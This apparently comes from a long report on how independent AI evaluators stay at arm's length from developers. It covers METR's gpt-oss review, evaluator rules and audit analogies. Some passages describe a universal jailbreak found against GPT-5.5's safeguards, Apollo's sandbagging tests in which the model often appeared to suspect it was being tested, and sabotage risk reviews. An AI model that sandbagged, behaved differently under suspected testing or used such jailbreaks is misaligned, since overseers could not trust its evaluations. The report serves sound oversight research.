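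OpenAI told METR that it decides by a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. METR acknowledges that this is consistent with the company's published policy. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning levels fixed before the tests. It did not share the levels, the reasoning behind them or how it set them. METR was thus like an adviser who improves the 200 virology questions without knowing that the threshold is 120. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers could show concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them, and update them regularly as new test results arrive.

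METR's post about the review also needed OpenAI's approval, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. The deleted passage was about how OpenAI had followed up on the request for criteria. Readers know about the passage only because METR disclosed the edit in a footnote.

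According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had involved. Early access to a developer's methods evidently doesn't have to come with as much developer control over what the evaluator publishes.

### How far the advice went

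OpenAI credits the reviewers with changes that include more training data on finding errors in procedures, a new test that the model could not have seen in training, and an updated virology test. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Wallace and colleagues write that they built the extra training data because their own first experiments had shown that the model trailed experts most at finding errors. Both accounts may be true, since METR and OpenAI's staff could easily have spotted the same weakness.

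Even with the extra material, gpt-oss was still worse than the experts at finding errors. The advice doesn't seem to have changed the conclusion, but it did make it more credible, because a low score is better evidence of low ability when the model has been trained for the task.

OpenAI also recorded its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations, though the model card does not name the reviewer behind each:

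- **Let the model make several attempts at each step and keep the best, in every evaluation.** OpenAI expected little gain. In the cybersecurity experiments, none of the additional elicitation methods, including versions of this one, had added more than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues also list a form of it among the methods that might have raised scores further.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that the test gave a signal it could get nowhere else, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
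- **Estimate how much refusals hold back closed models compared with open ones.** Past tests had shown closed models refusing few of the harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, so OpenAI thought the comparison would reveal little.

Publishing these reasons lets readers dispute them. The model card gives no reasons for the other eight recommendations that OpenAI did not act on, although METR says OpenAI explained privately why it had declined some of METR's.

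OpenAI acted on half of METR's recommendations and three quarters of the urgent ones, but the 14-day limit had already excluded anything slow. It took up five of METR's seven ideas on elicitation but only two of its six proposals for further evaluations. Of the urgent requests, it met least fully the one that would have let outsiders check its decision. This suggests that developers follow advice that improves the measurement quickly and leaves them free to decide what the result means. However, one review cannot establish a pattern, and the changes that METR expected from Anthropic are only slight further evidence.

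METR made no overall assessment of what gpt-oss could do and took no position on whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below High. According to the model card, the company engaged the outside experts to "independently review and validate" its method. A hurried reader could take this as approval of the model, much as readers of Kirk's footnote would assume that a statistician had approved the whole paper. METR at least published its own statement explaining the limits of its review.

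SecureBio reviewed the method and also tested the fine-tuned model, which it found generally better than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek but less reliable than o3. Because SecureBio had advised on the training method, its testing of the resulting model was a mild case of the self-review threat.

### Who should develop which test

Advising on a test is only one way for outsiders to shape it, since they can also build it themselves. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, ask who should do the building. Their co-authors include staff of SecureBio, the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute, all of which develop tests. They compare four approaches:

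| Who develops the test | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A government AI institute alone | Independent, secure, can use classified information | Expensive, and does nothing to help other developers of tests grow |
| A government institute with contracted experts | Adds specialist skill and keeps oversight easy | Expensive, and takes time to coordinate |
| Third parties with grants from governments or AI companies | Flexible, and several groups can check each other's work | Harder to control quality, and less accountable to the public |
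| The AI company | Has the expertise and model access, at low cost | Gains from a favourable result |

Thurnherr and colleagues say they have nine criteria for choosing among these, but list only eight. Four depend on the risk: how much subject expertise the test requires, whether it involves classified information, how urgent it is, and how strongly the people building it want to prevent the harm. The other four depend on the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily others can verify that it works. In their worked examples, they also consider two factors outside the eight: how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the methods are.

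They apply the criteria in two steps, asking first who can develop the test and then which of those candidates is suitable. A suitable candidate is quick and independent enough for the danger involved. A candidate whose interests differ from the public's may still be acceptable if a public body could detect soon enough that a test doesn't work. For example, the biology test could reasonably stay with the company if a government laboratory could read the 200 questions and see that a third of them came from a textbook. This would be harder to defend if nobody outside the company could see the questions.

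One of the memo's examples resembles the gpt-oss case. It would have a government institute work in-house, with full access to the model, to test whether the model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The memo notes that full access is especially useful when the developer will release the model openly, because attackers will then be able to fine-tune it too. The match is imperfect because the example assumes that the test may draw on classified information, which OpenAI's experiments did not. OpenAI developed the gpt-oss tests largely itself and took outside advice, an arrangement that falls between the memo's approaches. The advice improved the tests but did little about the conflict of interest that the memo lists as a drawback of company development, because OpenAI kept control of the thresholds and the decision.

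Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that developing, conducting and interpreting a test are hard to separate. An evaluator often needs detailed knowledge of a test's design to interpret the score. Elicitation makes the separation harder still, because it can involve trying a method on a model, looking at the result and trying again on the same model. Developing the method then requires about as much access as running the test. When METR recommended training gpt-oss on material closer to ProtocolQA, it was improving the experiment's design and also helping to determine how high the model would score.

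## Certifying results at arm's length

If OpenAI had asked METR to certify the gpt-oss result, METR would have been judging a score that its own advice might have changed. An evaluator at arm's length avoids this by staying out of the developer's experiment. But "certifying" can then mean several things. In the biology case, an evaluator could read the developer's argument that the model is below the threshold and agree with it, put the developer's 200 questions to the model again, or write its own questions. A system card could describe any of these with the same sentence, although they rule out different mistakes.

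### Agreeing with the developer's argument

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means deliberately working against the people who rely on the model, for instance by hiding faults in code it writes for them. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion.

METR read the report before Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic has since published most of the information behind its case, and METR commented on whether withholding the rest was appropriate. METR also asked for assurances about the models the report covered, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. Among other things, it learned how much effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown from one model to the next. This mattered because Anthropic's argument relied on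 the new models being broadly continuous with earlier ones, which the public could not check.

METR distinguished this sabotage review from a holistic assessment, in which "we independently build up a case for risk (or safety)". For the review, Anthropic supplied the evidence and arguments, and METR criticised them. METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

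So METR agreed that the risk was very low, provided Anthropic's account of the facts was accurate. This conditional agreement is still useful, because a company can easily draw a bad conclusion from accurate data. But someone who hears only that METR agreed might suppose that METR had tested the models for sabotage. METR would then resemble Kirk's data-blesser, despite having described its review carefully.

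The review also shows that an evaluator can talk extensively with a developer and still be at arm's length. One of METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about its training methods, which might have made the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) harder to monitor reliably. METR considered the interactive format valuable. It remained at arm's length because it had not produced the evidence it was judging, which is the condition that defines the role. This condition would be harder to meet if a developer rewrote its report around the reviewer's questions and then asked for a second opinion.

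### Running the developer's test again

An evaluator who reruns a test can check facts that a reviewer of the written argument has to take on trust. In the biology case, the evaluator would take the 200 questions, the answer key and the model the company is about to release. If the model again gets about 104 right, the company probably reported its result honestly and tested the right model. A score of 115 would need explaining. The staff may have tested an earlier version, or run the test several times and reported the lowest score.

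The evaluator needs the developer's harness and budget, as well as its questions, to make the comparison fair. OpenAI recommends that reports on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, state the number of turns, retries and tokens, along with the time and cost. A second team would need roughly the same information to repeat the work.

However, a faithful rerun repeats the test's faults. If six answers in the key are wrong, they will be wrong both times, and a third of the questions will still come from a textbook. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirming a developer's claims from adding methodological independence. A rerun only confirms that the company got the score it reported, and doesn't show that the score measures what a novice could do with the model's help.

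Many evaluations fall between a rerun and a new test. In one, OpenAI chose a set of malicious requests about hacking and asked UK AISI to test GPT-5.5's safeguards with them. The institute's experts chose the attack. They found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got the model to comply with all the requests, then used Codex to build a harness that reused it from turn to turn. This was strong evidence about the safeguards, since the outsiders had every reason to attack as hard as they could. If they had failed, though, a certificate could have covered only the kinds of request that OpenAI thought to include.

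### Writing an independent test

An evaluator that writes its own test can look for problems the developer did not think of. Apollo Research, for example, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, in situations where a high score might lead the developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still scored 100 per cent on two sets of questions and 99.6 per cent on a related task.

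Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning. It found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) in 52 per cent of these samples, and none in the comparison samples. The near-perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because a model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI gave it the traces, as it has done for Apollo and METR since GPT-5, so even an evaluator with its own test depends on what the developer lets it see.

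Keeping such a test secret is also difficult. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a technical report on this problem by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors. An evaluator usually reaches a model through the developer's API, an interface that sends questions to the company's computers and returns the answers. Testing a proprietary model this way gives the developer the questions in plain text. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Trask's team knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a test. The team ran a live evaluation designed to avoid handing over either the questions or the weights, but they ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

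SecureBio protects its biology tests mainly by limiting what it tells developers. It reports overall statistics instead of results for each question, and doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests. It also puts canary strings in its tests, which are unusual pieces of text that make leaked questions easier to find. Its contracts forbid companies from training on any part of a test, and it keeps some tasks entirely to itself as a held-out set. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on the held-out ones, its training data may have included those other tasks.

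Even so, running the held-out tasks through an ordinary API would put them on the developer's computers, and the evaluator would have to rely on the developer's promise not to look at or use them. The solutions would still be private, so a developer that broke its promise would have to work out the answers itself.

### Rules on independence

The rules evaluators have published so far define arm's length mostly in terms of money and control. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, issued AEF-1, its minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as "a standard and checklist". Transluce, a non-profit, founded and chairs the forum, and SecureBio helped develop the standard, so evaluators wrote these rules for themselves.

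Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that, under AEF-1, no one should take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own equity in it. They consider this strong guidance on financial conflicts.

Bak-Coleman (2026) is much less impressed, arguing in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He illustrates the gaps with a story in which the dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy start an AI company. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves and sets up an evaluator with money from a charity run by their father, who has invested in the company. During the evaluation, Ann offers Andy a job at four times his salary. Under the equity rule as Kalkar and colleagues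 summarise it, Andy might still have to step aside if a sister counts as immediate family, but the rule would not cover the job offer.

Past consulting is the gap in the employment check that matters most for test design. If Bak-Coleman is right, an evaluator could advise a developer on its 200 questions in the spring, certify the result in the autumn and still pass the check.

Individual evaluators have policies too. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives some details of an internal policy, and SecureBio has published the principles it follows in every assessment. The table compares both with AEF-1 and with the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer.

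| | Payment | Shares and other ties | Control of publication | Earlier advice or design help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AEF-1** | SecureBio applies it by refusing pay that depends on results | People with direct equity, or whose immediate family has it, step aside | SecureBio applies it by keeping control of its analysis and report | Past consulting escapes the employment check, according to Bak-Coleman |
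| **Open letter** | No reward that depends on the findings | No ownership or governance by frontier companies, and no other significant business with them | Full editorial control for the evaluator | Not named, but paid advice might count as other business |
| **Apollo Research** | Generally fair market value, never dependent on the outcome | No separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates; individuals with a financial interest step aside | No rule on the developer's say in the published norms | No rule in the published norms |
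| **SecureBio** | Costs or nothing, never dependent on results | No financial or organisational control by developers; disclosure of other conflicts | Developers can identify confidential business information but cannot hide poor results | No rule in the published principles |

Apollo thinks a healthy industry should pay evaluators properly, at least until someone finds a better mechanism. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover its costs and sometimes takes no payment. METR accepts no money from AI companies. All three meet AEF-1's condition on pay as SecureBio applies it, because none of them takes money that depends on its findings.

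Neither Apollo's published norms nor SecureBio's principles cover evaluators that help design the test, though both organisations have fuller policies on conflicts of interest, which may go further. SecureBio advised on training gpt-oss and then ran its own tests on the fine-tuned model, which would not have broken any of the principles in the table. The open letter's condition on "other significant commercial business" comes closest to a rule on design help. It might apply to a firm that earned most of its income from building a developer's tests, but probably not to a team that gave a few weeks of unpaid advice.

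European rules leave a similar question open. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, skill in testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

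None of those qualifications concerns payment, shares, control of publication or earlier work for the company. Helping with test design would therefore disqualify an evaluator only if it meant the evaluator was no longer "independent". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on what qualifications and independence should require.

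The US state of Illinois went further than the EU code by making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits that cover their assessments of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law does not specify who decides which auditors qualify.

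The requirement of financial independence clearly applies to payment and presumably to shares. It would not by itself settle who controls the published report, or stop an evaluator from redesigning a developer's biology test for free and auditing the result a year later. The evaluator would have no financial reason to be lenient, but it might still be reluctant to find fault with its own questions.

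### Two proposals for stricter separation

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A former employee would have to wait before auditing the company, and an auditor would have to wait before joining it. This would make the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story less tempting, since Andy could not take it straight away. Brundage and colleagues also call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

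They also propose that auditors be able to set their own measures and criteria, rather than only check the approach the company has chosen. In the biology case, an auditor could then decide that 120 correct answers is the wrong threshold, or that the 200 questions cannot support any threshold. The company would have a structured chance to correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusion. So an auditor can be heavily involved in test design and remain at arm's length, as long as it is designing its own test.

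Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At the next level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. METR's warning that a developer could have gamed its sabotage review is consistent with that low rating. An auditor's independence does little to expose a lie if the auditor still has to rely on the company's account of what happened.

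Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) propose a more elaborate system built around licensed evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). They borrow a rule from American financial law, which bars accounting firms from selling certain non-audit services to companies they audit. Likewise, an IVO should not sell advice or help with fixing problems to a company it evaluates.

A ban on selling advice would leave a large gap. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, made 17 recommendations on the gpt-oss experiments, and the ban would not have stopped it from certifying the result as well. The ban would remove the hope of further consulting fees, but to deal with the self-review threat, it would also have to cover free advice.

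Their proposed procedure for handling faults is more useful here because it shows where judgement stops and advice begins. An IVO that finds a serious problem should describe it and state what evidence would show that the company had dealt with it. The company then chooses a remedy, and the IVO tests again. In the biology case, an IVO could report that six answers in the key look wrong and ask for proof that qualified virologists had checked the new ones, but it would not write the new answers itself. The company would learn what to fix without the IVO certifying its own work.

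Kalkar and colleagues would also have the IVO record a plan before testing begins. The plan would identify the system version, the question, the methods and the evidence needed to answer it. The IVO could change the plan if it documented and justified the change, and its report would distinguish planned tests from further exploration. This suits the trial and error of elicitation reasonably well, because a reader could see which attempts came after the first results.

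IVOs would compete for an assignment by submitting these plans. A separate fund administrator would choose among them and pay the winner from a pool that companies must pay into. A company could object to an evaluator because of a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose a friendlier one. The IVO would be paid for finishing agreed stages of the work. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable finding, or for discovering more failures, since a bonus for failures could give it a reason to exaggerate them.

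The plan allows an IVO to conclude that it lacks enough evidence, which prevents a company from passing by withholding information. Without that option, an evaluator that never received a version of the model without refusal training might report 52 per cent on the biology test and leave readers to assume that the model had passed.

Several institutions in this plan don't exist yet, including the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators. The certificates would also go out of date quickly, because each would apply only to the version and uses that the IVO examined, and Kalkar and colleagues report that leading labs release a new model about every two months. If it took several months to choose an evaluator, settle disputes over access and run the tests, a model could be certified after its successor had come out.

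### What distance costs

The main objection to arm's-length evaluation is that it can make results less accurate. An evaluator who lacks the developer's knowledge of how to elicit the model's capabilities may certify a dangerous model as safe.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook contains the best evidence for this, including UK AISI's gain of up to 59 per cent from a tenfold token budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks with compaction, which condenses earlier steps so that the model keeps track of what matters in a long task. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

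A standard harness makes this problem worse. Testing all models in the same way protects an evaluator from accusations of helping one company and makes the scores easier to compare. METR does this when it estimates how long a task models can complete. But a test of whether a model stays below a risk threshold has to measure the model's strongest performance. OpenAI thinks it would be ideal to build a separate harness for each model and task, though it considers this impractical at present.

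OpenAI's solution is to advise the evaluators through its elicitation guidance and the baseline run in Codex. This reverses the arrangement for gpt-oss, where METR advised OpenAI. An evaluator that takes OpenAI's advice does not have to judge its own earlier recommendations, so there is no self-review threat, but there is a risk that OpenAI will influence how its own model is measured.

Supporters of arm's-length evaluation have several good replies. First, the 59 per cent figure is about budgets. UK AISI could spend more tokens on the models without knowing anything secret about them, and a developer or a public fund could supply those tokens without helping to design the tests. The compaction example supports the objection better, because an outsider might not have guessed how much compaction would help. But OpenAI has now published it, so any evaluator can use it.

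Poor elicitation is a problem only when the model scores below the threshold of 120. Suppose an evaluator with mediocre skills gets 126 correct answers from the biology model, and has ruled out leaked questions and loopholes in the scoring. Better elicitation could only confirm that the model is over the threshold. An evaluator could therefore report a dangerous capability without the developer's help, and seek technical advice before certifying that a capability is absent.

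Evaluators can check some of a developer's advice by trying it. If a developer recommends a tool that raises the score from 104 to 116, the evaluator can see that it works and inspect the extra answers for cheating. It doesn't need to trust the developer's motives, since the developer would have preferred the lower score. Advice that lowers a score, such as a suggestion to throw out certain questions as unfair, needs more scrutiny, as does a developer's assurance that nothing else would raise the score.

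A contract can also provide for both access and independence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend agreements that cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for evaluators. They warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. They suggest disclosing conflicts to make them easier to manage, and rotating evaluators to limit the familiarity that builds up over repeated assessments. However, each new evaluator would have to learn how to get the best from the model, which would strengthen the original objection.

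None of these replies fully addresses a method the developer knows about but does not mention. An evaluator could ask the developer to state in writing that it has disclosed its most effective elicitation methods, much as METR asked Anthropic for assurances about its models. The evaluator could then publish that statement next to the score and note that it could not check the claim.

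## Conflicts of interest when one body advises and judges

An evaluator that exchanges technical advice with a developer will probably get more accurate results, but readers also have to consider how else the relationship may affect its judgement. Accountants have dealt with this question for decades, because companies pay the same firms to audit their books and to advise them.

### Five threats to independence

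IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, sorts the threats to an accountant's judgement into five kinds. They apply to AI evaluators with little change, as the biology test shows:

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the biology test |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-review** | Failing to judge properly one's own earlier work, or a colleague's, when the present judgement relies on it | The evaluator wrote 40 of the questions in spring, and in autumn assumes that their answer key is right |
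| **Self-interest** | Letting a financial or other interest influence one's judgement | The model scores 118 while the evaluator is bidding for next year's contract, and the evaluator decides against another round of elicitation |
| **Familiarity** | Becoming too sympathetic or accepting through a long or close relationship | After two years of weekly calls, the evaluator takes the staff's word that they tested the final model and doesn't ask for the logs |
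| **Advocacy** | Promoting a client's position so far that one loses objectivity | The evaluator tells legislators that the developer's test is the best in the industry, then has to certify a result from it |
| **Intimidation** | Giving way to real or perceived pressure | A week before the report is due, the developer mentions that a rival could test the next model |

None of these conflicts requires dishonesty. Someone who spent a week on an answer key will have a reason for every answer in it, and may find those reasons more convincing than a stranger would. Reviewing the work of colleagues in the same firm is also self-review, so having one team advise and another certify may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

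IESBA gives accountants three ways to deal with a threat: remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. The level is acceptable if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would probably conclude that the accountant was complying with the code. That test is hard to apply to AI evaluators because their contracts are mostly private. IESBA also distinguishes between independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of compromising influences, and independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would make the same outsider doubt the accountant's independence of mind. A reader who has only one sentence about an evaluator in a system card can judge little beyond independence in appearance.

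### Being paid and having advised

An evaluator that advises a developer can end up with its own work to defend, even if the advice was unpaid, as METR's was on gpt-oss. Arguments about AI evaluators are mostly about money, which is a separate source of conflict. An evaluator that charges a developer $500,000 to run a held-out test has a strong reason to want a second contract, even though it has given no advice.

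The two conflicts can even push an evaluator toward opposite decisions. Suppose the evaluator wrote some of the biology questions, the model scores 126, and the developer complains that several of those questions are ambiguous. Whether or not they are, an evaluator that wants more of the developer's money will be tempted to agree, while one that is proud of its questions will be tempted to defend them, which in this case hurts the developer.

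Fixing one conflict may therefore leave the other in place. An evaluator paid from a common fund doesn't have to please the developer to get paid, but it may still be judging results on tests it helped design. If advisers are barred from certifying, the certifier has no tests of its own to defend, but it may still hope for repeat business. The evidence from other fields is much better on conflicts over payment than on conflicts over advice.

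### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant ordinarily chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

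Gujarat already had rules against bad audits. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), well below the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

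For the treatment plants, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
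- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

At the plants that still chose their own auditors, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just within it. The new arrangement made such reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's reports for one group with its reports for the other, so replacing worse auditors with better ones cannot explain it. The plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

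The higher fee alone probably wasn't enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more on an honest audit, while the pool paid only 21,000 more than the usual price. But because the experiment made all four changes at once, it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without the repeat visits, a plant could have secretly paid its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still have gained clients by being lenient.

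The Gujarat experiment provides evidence about who should choose, pay and check auditors, but little about whether auditors should also give advice. The auditors had to recommend pollution controls to the plants, and the experiment left that duty in place, so auditors can evidently give advice and still report truthfully. But advising a factory on pollution controls is more like advising an AI developer on safeguards than like writing a test and later marking it.

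The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two laboratories that sample the same drain should get similar readings, but two evaluators can honestly get different scores from the same model because one is better at elicitation. Paying evaluators for matching scores could therefore penalise the more skilled one. A checker could instead rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests with the same harness, but this would catch only misreporting, not half-hearted elicitation.

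### Rating agencies with something else to sell

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the grade. In 2010 India began requiring agencies to disclose which rated companies also bought other services from them, such as risk management or industry analysis. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to compare ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year.

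On average, an agency that sold a company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than an agency that rated the same company but sold it no other services. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from AA to AA+. Comparing different companies would probably overstate the difference. Companies that bought such services were rated about three notches higher than others in the same industry, but most of that gap seems to reflect which companies bought them, since 31 per cent of companies with the top rating did, compared with under 1 per cent of those below investment grade.

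Baghai and Becker found that, among companies with the same rating, those that had bought other services from the agency were more likely to default within a year, and more so the more they had paid. This is evidence against the argument that agencies have good reason to be more confident in the companies they advise because they know them better. The agencies had firewalls and sold their other services through separate subsidiaries, so a similar internal separation may not solve the problem for AI evaluators.

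The study is mainly about payment. Companies ordinarily pay for all their ratings, so the agencies differed in how much else they earned from the client, and the effect grew with that amount. An agency that sells a client industry analysis also seldom ends up rating its own work.

Rating agencies also sell a service that is much more like helping to design a test. In a rating assessment, a company describes a merger or share buyback it is considering, and the agency says what rating would probably follow. Robin Monro-Davies, then chief executive of Fitch, said in 2001 that the agency had considered offering this service and had seen the conflict. After guaranteeing a top rating, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards." Fitch started offering the service the next year. An AI evaluator would be in the same position if it agreed in spring that a score below 120 would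 show the model was safe to release, then realised in autumn that the test was too easy to pass.

Since 2009, a US rule has barred credit rating agencies from rating their own work, such as a financial product that a bank developed after consulting them. Baghai and Becker doubt that the rule changes much in practice, because it is hard to separate forbidden advice from the ordinary feedback a client gets during a rating. Similarly, when an AI evaluator explains that it won't accept a result because the questions come from a textbook, it also tells the developer how to change the test.

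### Accountants who consult for audit clients

The accounting studies have conflicting results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson's *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* used fees that American companies had to disclose from February 2001. More than 95 per cent of the 3,074 companies in the sample bought non-audit services from their auditor, and these services made up about half of the average company's payments to its auditor, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

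Companies that spent a larger share of their auditor's fees on services other than the audit were more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. Moving from the lowest quarter of companies to the highest by this share raised the chance of matching or just beating forecasts by 8 per cent. These companies also made larger unexplained accounting adjustments, which suggests that auditors let them adjust their reported profits within the rules. Companies that paid more for the audit itself did less of this, perhaps because they were paying for more auditing. A further test found no link between buying other services and reporting slightly higher profits than the year before.

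An auditor that doubts a client can stay in business should say so in a "going concern" opinion. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between auditors' willingness to give this warning and the fees they received for other services.

Both results could be right. An auditor that lets a client report an extra cent of profit runs little risk, but one that stays silent about a company about to collapse may end up in court within a year. If fear of exposure keeps auditors honest, an AI evaluator has a weaker incentive to be honest, because a mistaken report that a model is below a biological risk threshold may stay hidden for years, or for good if nobody misuses the model.

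Later work complicates this explanation. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned higher fees for other services did give fewer going-concern warnings. Those auditors may have been lenient, or they may have had a better idea of which clients would survive. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* suggests that studies with null results may have used measures too weak to detect a problem.

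These studies mostly test the effect of additional income from the client. They cannot fully separate it from the effect of having advised the client, because auditors who earned more from consulting had usually done more of it. The consulting was also not assigned at random, so companies that wanted to make their profits look better may have bought more of it.

The rating, pollution and profit studies all found bias concentrated near thresholds. False pollution readings bunched just within the legal limit, ratings inflation was most marked near important grades such as BBB-, and companies reported the extra cent of profit they needed to reach a target. An AI risk threshold creates the same temptation, so a score just below it, such as 118, deserves more suspicion than a score of 60. But with only a few frontier models a year, nobody could reliably detect a suspicious cluster of such scores.

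### A preference for one's own work

The best attempt to isolate how having helped a developer affects an evaluator's judgment is a small simulation in ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. It concerns companies such as Scale AI, which has sold training data to AI developers while also ranking their models. Two language models of similar ability, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the new models' replies to 805 other questions.

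GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers in 51 per cent of comparisons, while Claude, judging the same replies, preferred that model in only 39 per cent. Each judge was more inclined to favour the model trained on its own answers, even though neither stood to win a contract.

This is weak evidence about human evaluators, because the judges were language models and the questions were partly matters of taste, whereas the biology test has an answer key. But someone has to write the key. If the evaluator's virologists favour one way of rescuing a failed cell culture, they may mark an equally good alternative wrong, and they are unlikely to notice the mistake when they review the test.

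### The Sarbanes-Oxley ban

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, discuss Arthur Andersen, the best-known case of an auditor with a conflict of interest. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which regulates both how auditors are paid and the advice they give clients, but clients still pay their own auditors.

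Section 201 forbids a firm from auditing a public company while providing it with certain other services. The list covers bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, outsourced internal auditing, management and human resources, investment services, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. A new oversight board can add to the list or grant exemptions. The auditor may still provide other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells investors. The committee can approve very small purchases later.

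Much of the list deals with self-review. An auditor who kept the books would be checking its own entries, and one who valued a factory would later have to judge its own valuation. The closest AI equivalent would be an evaluator that builds a developer's test harness and then certifies the scores the harness produces.

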